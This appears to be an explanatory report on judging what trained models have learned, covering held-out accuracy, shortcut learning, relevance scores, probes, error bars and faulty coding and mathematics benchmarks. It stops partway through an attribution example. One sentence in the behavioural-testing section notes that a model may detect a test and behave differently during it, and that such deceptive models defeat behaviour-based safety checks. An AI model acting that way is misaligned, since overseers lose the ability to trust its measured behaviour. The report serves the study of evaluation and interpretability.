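# Evaluating What a Trained Model Has Learned: Predictive Accuracy, Input Relevance and Internal Representations

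## Three ways to ask what a trained model has learned

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from written instructions. Such programs label photographs, screen X-ray images and translate text. Their makers can know every detail of the training and still not know what rule the model learned. To find out, researchers can measure how often the model's predictions are right, work out which parts of an input a prediction depends on, or examine the numbers that the model computes between input and answer. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and each can mislead in its own way.

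Most of the models in this report are neural networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes such a network as a collection of neurons in successive layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input. The last layer produces the output, such as one score for "circle" and one for "square".

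Before training, the weights are typically random and the output is useless. The training procedure measures how far the model's outputs are from the known answers for a set of examples, and calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process until the outputs fit the examples.

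The designers pick the examples, the arrangement of layers and the measure of error, but nobody writes down what a circle is. The rule is whatever the adjusted weights compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, makes the same point that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The examples seldom determine the rule either, because many different rules can fit them.

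### Predictions, inputs and internal states

The most familiar question about a trained model is whether it predicts correctly. Researchers usually answer it with held-out data, which come from the same source as the training examples but are not used in training. The share of correct predictions on these data, called held-out accuracy, helps identify a model that has merely memorised its training examples. It is much less informative about how well the model will predict under distribution shift, when the data it is later used on differ from the data it was trained on.

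*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer depended on category, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use the object's position rather than its shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. At least three rules, based on shape, position and pixel count, therefore fitted the data, and testing on held-out pictures with the same layout could not show which one the network had learned. The position rule is a shortcut, meaning a rule that predicts well on data from the training source because of a coincidence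 in that data and fails where the coincidence is absent.

One can also ask which parts of the input a prediction depends on. An attribution method gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a relevance score that measures how much the prediction depends on it. Another method is intervention, which means deliberately changing the input to see how the output changes. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used both methods on an image classifier with excellent accuracy on horses. In certain horse pictures, the relevance scores were concentrated in the lower left corner, on a source tag. This printed line of text appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

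Neither of these approaches requires examining the layers between input and output. Montavon and colleagues say explicitly that they seek a functional understanding of how outputs relate to inputs, and they leave the model's inner workings aside. The remaining question is what the model's internal states encode and what the model uses. An internal representation is the way a model's activations carry information about the input. Researchers often look for one by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property from another model's activations. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a picture shows a circle, that layer contains information about shape.

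However, a model does not necessarily use all the information present in its representations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) distinguishes between whether information can be extracted from a representation and whether it influences the model's behaviour. Testing for influence requires intervening on the activations. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a probe's result alone as evidence of correlation, and as causal evidence only when someone changes what the probe found and observes the effect.

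### A constructed example

The following case is invented, and simpler than any real network. A model must class pictures as circle or square. In the training source every circle is red and every square is blue. To keep the two properties apart, let each picture reach the model in two pieces, a black-and-white outline and a single colour value. Write *s* = +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and *c* = +1 for red and −1 for blue. A positive output means "circle". Now take three models that training might have produced:

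- Model A works out *s* from the outline and outputs *s*. It discards the colour.
- Model B outputs *c*. It discards the outline in its first layer.
- Model C works out both *s* and *c*, and both are there in its activations, but its last layer outputs 0·*s* + 1·*c*.

In the training source, *s* equals *c* for every picture, so the three models always give the same output. All of them score 100% on held-out pictures from that source, and testing them on more such pictures would not distinguish them. Training could not have selected between them by their errors either, because none of them makes any. When the colours are swapped, so that circles are blue and squares are red, Model A still scores 100%, but Models B and C get every picture wrong. Guessing would score 50%, so their score of 0% shows that B and C are still consistently applying a rule other than the one the designers wanted.

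Relevance scores would have shown that B and C rely on colour, without any recoloured pictures. All the relevance falls on the outline for Model A and on the colour value for B and C. Ordinary photographs are less clear-cut because the same pixel carries colour and part of an outline, so a map of relevant pixels shows where a prediction comes from but may not show which property of that place matters. The scores do not distinguish B from C, and should not, because the two models compute the same output from every possible input.

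A probe for shape can distinguish Model B from Model C if the researcher trains and tests it on pictures whose colours are independent of their shapes. On the original pictures, the probe succeeds on all three models, even though Model B's activations contain only colour, because colour perfectly predicts shape in those pictures. On the new pictures, it still succeeds on Models A and C but falls to chance, 50%, on Model B. The probe needs to be trained as well as tested on the new pictures. A probe trained on the original ones may learn to rely on colour, and it would then fail on Model C too, even though Model C's activations contain shape information.

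| Analysis | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, held-out pictures from the training source | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, colours swapped | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Where the relevance scores fall | outline | colour | colour |
| Shape probe, original pictures | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Shape probe, colours independent of shape | succeeds | chance | succeeds |
| Reversing the internal shape information | answer flips | nothing to reverse | answer unchanged |

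The last row is the intervention on activations. For a red circle, *s* and *c* are both +1. Setting the internal *s* to −1 and changing nothing else flips Model A's answer to "square", while Model C's output stays at 0·(−1) + 1·(+1) = 1. Of the tests of the model's internals, only this one shows that Model C computes shape but doesn't use it; the probe result is the same for C as for A. In this example, the swapped colours had already implied that Model C doesn't use shape, because two properties with two values each make only four kinds of picture and the behaviour on all four is known. Real inputs vary in too many ways to test every combination.

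Models B and C never disagree about a picture, but they differ in how easily they can be repaired. Refitting only the last layer, on a few pictures with independent colours, can turn Model C into a shape classifier by moving its weight from *c* to *s*. This doesn't work for Model B because it has no *s* to give weight to.

### How real networks compare

Both kinds of model have real counterparts, though the real cases are less clear-cut. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on synthetic pictures in which shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. They then trained and tested their probes on pictures in which the two properties were uncorrelated, a precaution also needed for Model B. The probes recovered colour almost perfectly from the trained network. They recovered shape considerably less well, and in two of the layers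 less well than from the same network before training. Training therefore made the network more like Model B, but only partly. An untrained network already preserves a fair amount of information about its input, and training reduced the shape information without removing it, so probes on real networks should not be expected to fall all the way to 50% accuracy.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes networks much more like Model C. In one set of experiments, the top half of each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed an image from one of two categories that were harder to tell apart. During training the two halves always agreed. The networks relied entirely on the easy half, and their accuracy was 0% on the worst-affected group of pictures, those where the halves disagreed. Yet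 a simple classifier fitted to the activations recovered the harder category with high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or garments. With photographs of cars and trucks, it did so only if the training data had included some pictures in which the halves disagreed.

In a slightly different test, they trained a network on bird photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the worst group of mismatched pictures, but 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network therefore does use the bird when the background gives no information. It resembles a Model C whose last layer gives shape a modest weight that colour usually overrides, which is probably more common than a weight of exactly zero. The network had also already been trained on a large general collection of photographs, so it did not learn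 about birds from the biased pictures alone.

These two groups of researchers partly disagree. Kirichenko and colleagues first present their result as contrary to the earlier finding that networks ignore the harder property. Later in the paper they describe it more mildly as an addition to that finding, because cases of suppression can be constructed but in many practical cases the network learns the harder property anyway. *Complexity Matters* (2024) cites the later experimental work as showing that ordinary training does pick up the harder property as long as the coincidence in the data is not perfect. The perfect coincidence in the circles-and-squares example is therefore the condition most favourable to a Model B, but even under that condition the digit and garment experiments produced something closer to Model C, which a held-out score cannot distinguish from Model B.

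Networks can also encode information that doesn't help with the task they are trained on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense still reached 82.8% accuracy on one of these models, compared with 82.9% on a counterpart trained on the same amount of ordinary text and 50% by chance. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word representations that the models used.

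### Checking against the model and against the world

Suppose someone says, "Model B called this picture a circle because it is red." This explanation correctly describes what Model B computes, since the model's answer changes if the circle is painted blue. But the model's rule is wrong, because redness has nothing to do with being a circle. We therefore need to check separately whether an explanation matches what the model computes and whether the rule it describes is correct.

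Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, identify two points at which error enters. A model can poorly approximate the relationships in the data, which they call a failure of predictive accuracy. An interpretation can also poorly approximate the model, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy, "the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures the relationships learned" by the model. An explanation with high descriptive accuracy is more commonly called faithful, meaning it matches what the model computes, whether or not it looks sensible to people. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, keep these two kinds of accuracy as the baseline for any interpretation method. They call the check against the data a reality check, and they ask for several measures of accuracy across the important subgroups, since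 a single average can hide a group on which the model fails.

How sensible an explanation looks is a poor guide to how faithful it is to the model. Suppose an attribution method highlighted the outline when applied to Model B. The picture would reassure anyone who knows what a circle is, but it would describe nothing that Model B does. Similarly, the shape probe succeeds on Model B's activations for the original pictures because the colours in those pictures reveal their shapes. A reader could easily mistake that success for evidence that Model B computes shape.

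A pattern can also hold throughout the data but not in the world. "Red things are circles" is true of every picture in the training source, including held-out ones, but false of shapes in general. So an explanation can be faithful to the model and consistent with all the available data, yet wrong about the subject. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that no explanation of a model can establish by itself whether a reported property belongs to the phenomenon, because the explanation has access only to the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds a warning about causes. Painting a square red causes Model B to answer "circle", and an intervention would prove it, but this causal link is a fact about the model and supports no conclusion about what makes a thing a circle.

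How much each check matters depends on why somebody is asking. Murdoch and colleagues note that descriptive accuracy can matter more in an audit, such as one testing whether a classifier treats people differently by race. The auditor needs an accurate description of the classifier's rule even if the rule is bad, because bad rules are what the audit is meant to find. A biologist who hopes to learn from a model which genes interact also needs the rule itself to be correct, and will usually have to test that in the laboratory.

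## The case for judging a model by its predictions

Anyone can compare a prediction with what happened, without a theory of how the model works. The same comparison applies to a one-line formula and to a network with billions of weights, so it can rank two models that have nothing in common internally. Explanations are harder to check because researchers first have to agree on what a correct one would look like. People who judge models by their predictions therefore want to know how well a model predicts before they consider any explanation of how it does so.

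### Breiman's argument and its critics

Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave the best-known defence of judging a model by its predictions. He had joined the statistics department at Berkeley after thirteen years as a consultant, and he thought his new colleagues had their priorities wrong. He pictured nature as a black box, with input variables *x* going in one side and responses *y* coming out the other. Most statisticians assumed a formula for the inside of the box, fitted its parameters to the data, and drew conclusions from the parameters. A small minority, along with a young community outside statistics, treated the inside as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted *y* well.

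Breiman complained that conclusions from a fitted formula "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". If the formula imitates nature poorly, the conclusions may be wrong, and the usual checks often miss the problem. In a simulation with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, he found that the standard tests did not reject a straight-line formula until the curvature was extreme. He preferred to compare the model's output with nature's for the same case.

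Breiman's main example used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability, misclassified 17.4% of patients left out of the fitting. Its coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most. But when Breiman ran it on those two alone, the error rate rose to 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% he would have got by predicting that everyone survives. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many randomly varied decision trees by majority vote, had an error rate of 12.3% and pointed to variables 12 and 17 instead. A forest using either of these alone had an error rate of 14.3%. Logistic regression also did better with variable 12 alone (15.7%) than with all 19.

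So comparing predictive accuracy showed that an explanation that had seemed sound was a bad one. Breiman concluded that higher accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. The example is limited evidence for that claim, because the difference between error rates of 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight patients. He averaged over 100 random splits of the data, which reduces the effect of any one split but can't make up for having only 155 people.

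The journal printed comments from four statisticians. D. R. Cox objected that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. A test set taken from existing records can't directly check such a prediction, and Cox thought these predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about cases like this one, but he thought Cox was far too reluctant to use algorithmic models elsewhere.

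Bradley Efron wrote that "prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient", since most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. He also distrusted comparisons between new and old methods, because researchers easily put more effort into tuning the exciting new one. Breiman answered that a model which barely beats predicting "everyone survives" should not be trusted much about causes. That seems right, but it only makes accuracy a precondition for believing an explanation, which Efron could accept. Twenty years later, in *The Two Cultures*, Kass still thought that Breiman had used "one component of science to mischaracterize the whole".

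Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, was more sympathetic. His team already judged its formulas by how well they worked on a test sample. His practical concerns were that the population changes after the test sample is drawn and that analysts are tempted to look at the sample while they tune their models.

### What a held-out score estimates

To say exactly what a held-out score measures, start with a loss function L(*y*, *ŷ*), a number for how bad the prediction *ŷ* is when the truth is *y*. In classification the usual loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss of a model *f* is its average loss over every case that the source could produce:

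R(*f*) = E[L(Y, *f*(X))]

Nobody can compute this, since it would take an infinite test set. The held-out estimate replaces it with an average over *n* test cases:

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) × [L(*y*₁, *f*(*x*₁)) + … + L(*yₙ*, *f*(*xₙ*))]

With the 0-or-1 loss, the average held-out loss is one minus held-out accuracy. It is, on average, a correct estimate of the expected loss on new cases from the same source, provided the test cases are independent draws from that source and nobody used them to build or choose the model. The average loss on the training cases is usually too low an estimate, because training adjusted the weights to reduce the loss on those cases. The difference between held-out loss and training loss is the generalisation gap.

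A model can score perfectly on its training data without having learned anything useful. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They used a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories and replaced every training label with a random one, so that there was nothing to learn but the list of answers. Ordinary image networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures. On held-out pictures, a network trained on random labels does no better than chance, which is 10%.

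The choice of held-out data also matters. In the 1970s, Breiman worked on a project to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead, using more than 450 weather variables recorded over seven years. He fitted the formulas to the first five years and tested them on the last two, which imitates how a forecaster would use them. A random split of the days could have put a Tuesday in the training set and the following Wednesday, with much the same weather, in the test set. The test showed, before the final formula was put to use, that it gave too many false alarms, and the project failed.

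### Error bars

Suppose that a model gets 900 of 1,000 held-out items right. A different 1,000 items would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/1000) ≈ 0.0095,

or 0.95 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the data are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 88.1% to 91.9%.

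Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two models can take thousands of test items. If one scores 90% and the other 91%, each on its own separate set of *n* items, the standard error of the difference is √((0.09 + 0.0819)/*n*). The one-point difference reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5% significance threshold, only when *n* is about 6,600 per model. Even then, if the true difference is one point, a repeat of the experiment would reach the threshold only about half the time. Reaching it 80% of the time takes about 13,500 items per model.

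The comparison needs far fewer items if both models answer the same ones, because items that both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between their scores. Suppose only the second model is right on 2% of the items, and only the first is right on 1%. The standard error of the difference is then √((0.03 − 0.0001)/*n*), and about 1,150 shared items are enough for the difference to reach 1.96 standard errors. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish such paired differences along with the standard error of each score.

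These formulas fail if the items are not independent. Ten attempts at one question give less information than one attempt at each of ten questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones, and many published improvements of a point or two are too small to distinguish from chance.

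### Baselines and calibration

A score also needs a baseline. Breiman's logistic regression has an accuracy of 82.6%, only 3.2 percentage points above the 79.4% obtained by predicting survival for every patient. A report should at least include the score of the simplest rule that ignores the inputs.

Many models also give a probability with each answer, which accuracy ignores. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% are right. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 items right. The first gives every answer a probability of 99%, so it is overconfident by nine points. The second is calibrated. It gives 98% to 750 answers, of which 735 are right, and 66% to the other 250, of which 165 are right. A hospital using the second model could pass those 250 less certain cases to a doctor, but the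 first model's probabilities would give it no way to choose which cases to pass on.

Calibration is not enough by itself either. A model that gives each of the hepatitis patients a 20.6% chance of dying is perfectly calibrated on those records but useless for deciding whom to treat. A loss computed from the probabilities can reward both properties. One such loss is the squared difference between the stated probability that the answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average loss is 0.098 for the overconfident model and 0.071 for the calibrated one.

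### When the test is at fault

An error bar estimates how much a model's score would vary with a different sample of test items. It doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key or for items the model has already seen.

Leakage is information about the answers that reaches a model during development but will not be available when people use the model. If a hospital splits its X-rays at random, images of the same patient can land in both the training and test sets, and a model can score well by recognising the patient. Contamination is the specific case where the training data include test items or their answers. Hoadley's peeking is a milder problem, but its effects accumulate. If a team tests twenty models, each with a true accuracy of 90% and a standard error of 0.95 points, and reports the best score, that score will average about 91.8%, assuming the models' scores vary independently.

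Image researchers had reused the same few test sets for years, so there was good reason to suspect that some of their progress came from fitting those sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and improvements on the old test sets went with even larger improvements on the new ones. They therefore attributed the drop more to slightly harder images than to overuse of the old test sets. The old scores were a fairly good guide to which model was better but a poor guide to absolute accuracy, even on data meant to be the same.

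Recent audits have found worse faults in tests for language models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model is given a description of each problem and must change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the review found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests require a function name that the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Others check for functionality that the description doesn't include.

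OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate is not an estimate for the whole set. It does imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. The choice also makes reviewers more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests so lax that bad code passes, since problems with lax tests would mostly be counted as successes.

OpenAI also found contamination. For some problems, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original human fix or verbatim details of the task. This makes the strict tests harder to interpret, because a model that has memorised the original fix can supply the function name that the task doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but the score doesn't show how much of that gain came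 from programming ability and how much from memory. OpenAI's own models compete on this benchmark, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software agents and researchers judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while engineers who reviewed the same suspicious tasks counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least ten of the 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory.

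Keeping a benchmark's problems private helps prevent contamination but does not fix wrong answer keys. FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, hard enough to take a specialist hours or days. Its maintainers released a second version on 12 June 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page reports errors in 42% of the problems. The maintainers corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In the hardest tier, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal. With only 43 problems left in that tier, a score of 50% would have a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. The problems are also not completely private, since OpenAI funded the project and has exclusive access to part of it.

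For a newer benchmark, Epoch AI chose 68 problems with no known solution as of August 2026. A model whose training data end before then cannot have memorised a solution. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out any problems solved by the time the models' training data were collected.

These faults mean that a bare percentage deserves much less trust than its precision suggests, but they don't refute the case for judging models by their predictions. The auditors found the faults by comparing outputs with tasks and answers, as that view recommends, and could then fix or discard the faulty items.

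### Why consistency can't replace accuracy

When there is no answer key, we can ask a model the same thing many times and check whether its answers agree, though they can agree and still be wrong. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested this with eye charts. Each chart had 61 copies of the letter E, and four commercial models had to report which way each letter pointed. On four of the charts, all the letters pointed the same way, so a consistent model should give the same answer 61 times.

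Google's Gemini, in its default "Fast" mode, gave a single answer throughout on 96% of its trials with these charts. Its accuracy over all the E charts was 43.0%. It read the right-facing chart almost perfectly, but got only 11.0% of the letters right on the left-facing chart, 1.4% on the downward one and none on the upward one. It was the least accurate of the eight combinations of model and mode, yet it would have passed a check for consistency. Agreement with the majority answer across all the models was a far better measure, with a correlation of 0.998 with true accuracy. However, each model's own answers counted towards that majority, and the method fails whenever most of the models make the same mistake.

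Wasif and colleagues give a 95% interval of 41.9 to 44.1% for Gemini's accuracy, treating every letter as an independent item. But a model that gives the same answer to a whole chart is nearly always right or wrong about all 61 letters together. In the extreme case, each chart counts as one item, and the interval should be √61 times as wide, or almost eight times. Accuracy also varied with the setting. Anthropic's Claude scored 98.6% in an earlier evaluation through its programming interface but 71.7% in the consumer chat app with the same prompt, almost entirely because it misread the upward chart in the app. The operators did not always record the exact model version, so it's unclear why Claude misread that chart.

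### From accuracy to behavioural testing

Someone who takes Cox's objection seriously can still judge a model by its predictions, by testing them under more conditions. This is called behavioural testing, and it still does not examine the model's internals.

The most direct way to judge a model by its predictions is to test it under distribution shift. Hoadley tested one of his credit-scoring formulas on the usual test sample and on three more from one, two and three years later. The formula used 27 characteristics of each customer, where about 15 was typical, and he had worried that it was overfitted. It beat a smaller formula on all four samples, which is much stronger evidence against overfitting than the first sample alone.

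Another approach is to change one property of the input and compare the outputs. A bank could resubmit loan applications with only the applicants' names changed. Any systematic difference in the answers would show that names affect the model's decisions, even if the bank didn't know which loans should be granted. The eye-chart experimenters similarly varied their instructions, adding or removing a rule for working out which way an E points. In Fast mode, the rule raised the accuracy of xAI's Grok from 51.9% to 76.8% and lowered Claude's by 8.3 percentage points. A model's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on the prompt.

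Researchers can also test a model on a new task that should be easy if the model has learned what they hope. This can be a severe test, since a network may predict planets' positions very accurately and still do badly at predicting the forces between them.

Behavioural testing has limits that more data of the same kind won't remove. Two models can give the same outputs on every test and differ on other inputs, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. Barez and colleagues consider behaviour-based safety measures unreliable against deceptive models for similar reasons. Someone also has to think of the right test. Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the source tag onto the Ferrari because relevance scores had already highlighted the tag.

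## The case for asking which inputs a prediction depends on

People who compute relevance scores also want accurate models, but they worry that a model can be right for a reason that won't last, such as a shortcut that held-out examples don't expose. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare such a model to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

Each prediction is explained separately because a complex model may have different reasons for different predictions. A linear formula gives each input the same weight in every case, but a neural network may recognise one ship by its sails and another by its wheelhouse. Averaging the relevant places over all ships would mostly point to the middle of the picture, which reveals little about how the network recognises them.

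They also value relevance scores as a guide to which behavioural tests to run, as in the Ferrari experiment. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability*, which concerns models that predict how drug molecules fit into proteins, goes further and claims that only direct observation of which inputs a model uses can prove that the model has learned the physics. This claim seems too strong, because relevance scores come from a calculation with its own assumptions, and two reasonable calculations can disagree.

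### The horse photographs

The photographs in the horse study came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures that researchers had used for almost a decade without noticing the source tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to compare a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network already trained on a larger collection. The Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that applies a linear formula to summary statistics of small image patches. It scored 80.45% on horses in average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the horse pictures above the rest, and the neural network scored 81.60%.

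Their relevance maps colour each pixel according to its score. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but on the tagged pictures the Fisher classifier's maps highlighted the tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. The Fisher classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane.

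The network was also more accurate over all 20 categories, at 72.12% against 59.99% for the Fisher classifier, so accuracy alone would have been enough to choose the right model. But that comparison wouldn't have shown what was wrong with the Fisher classifier, or that its good score on horses deserved less trust than its other results suggested.

The maps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the next layer, the relevance of neuron *i* is

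Rᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

A person can study a few of these maps but not thousands, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis to sort them. It computes a map for every picture in a category and shrinks the maps to a common size. Then it applies spectral clustering, which links maps that resemble each other and uses the eigenvalues of a matrix describing those links to find groups. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates that the groups are well separated. A person then works out what the maps in each group have in common.

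The analysis found four groups among the Fisher classifier's horse pictures. The relevance fell on a horse and rider in one group, and on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. The other two showed the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. These were presumably separate because the tag lands in a different place once the maps have the same shape. If so, the method would probably have more trouble with a shortcut that can appear anywhere in a picture. A person also has to decide which groups are shortcuts, which isn't always obvious because the rider, like the hurdles, isn't part of the horse.

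The grouping also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had looked like the sound model of the two. The network needs square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the edges by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing how the edges were filled strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed the problem earlier when they inspected the network's maps by eye.

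Relevance scores don't show whether a reason is bad. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its relevance maps assigned no relevance to the flippers, because the network scored by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid a penalty. This is a good rule for winning the video game, although it would fail on a real pinball table.

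### Four methods, step by step

Let *f*(*x*) be the output to explain, such as the score for "horse", and let *x* = (*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) be the inputs. Most attribution methods compare *x* with a neutral reference input *x*′ that represents the absence of information. For photographs, this is often a black image.

The earliest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly:

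*a*ᵢ = ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, evaluated at *x*

Computing the gradient of a prediction with respect to its inputs takes little computation, because it needs only the kind of backward calculation that training uses, applied to the inputs instead of the weights. Many researchers multiply the gradient for each input *x*ᵢ by *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′, where *x*ᵢ′ is a reference value. For a linear formula and reference values of zero, the product is the input's weight times its value.

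A gradient measures how a small change to the input would affect the prediction, which is not quite the same as measuring what produced it. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation on a network playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Relevance propagation highlighted the ball, while the gradient was largest in the area around it, where moving the ball would have changed the output most.

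Occlusion replaces one input with its reference value and records how far the output falls:

*a*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *x*ᵢ replaced by *x*ᵢ′)

For photographs, researchers usually cover a patch rather than a single pixel. They can use this method, called occlusion, without access to the model's weights. They only need to run the model once on the original picture and once with each patch covered.

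Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method called integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from the reference input to the actual input, computes the gradient at many points along the way, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has moved:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

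Here α is the fraction of the journey completed. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a cost or payoff among players who produced it together. To apply them to a model, start at the reference input, put the inputs in a random order, and switch them to their actual values one at a time. Each input's score is the change in the output when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders. Equivalently,

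φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S)]

S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before *i* in a random order. The value *v*(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley. Other versions fill in the missing inputs from the data, which causes problems when inputs are correlated.

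An exact calculation requires running the model on every combination of actual and reference values. With 20 inputs, there are 1,048,576 combinations, so researchers usually estimate the result from a sample of the orders in which inputs can be switched from reference to actual values. Even one order takes about 10,000 runs for a 100-by-100-pixel picture.

A related method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on them, counting the copies nearest to the original most heavily. The fitted weights are the relevance scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that one choice of how heavily to count each copy makes such a fit return exactly the Shapley values.

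### A model with two sufficient inputs

Suppose a model computes *f* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), the actual input is (1, 1) and the reference input is (0, 0). The output is 1 at the actual input and 0 at the reference input. Changing either *x*₁ or *x*₂ alone from 0 to 1 is enough to raise the output to 1.

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in either input has no effect and both gradients are 0. Occlusion also gives 0 for both inputs, since *f*(0, 1) and *f*(1, 0) are still 1. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the output depends on neither input.

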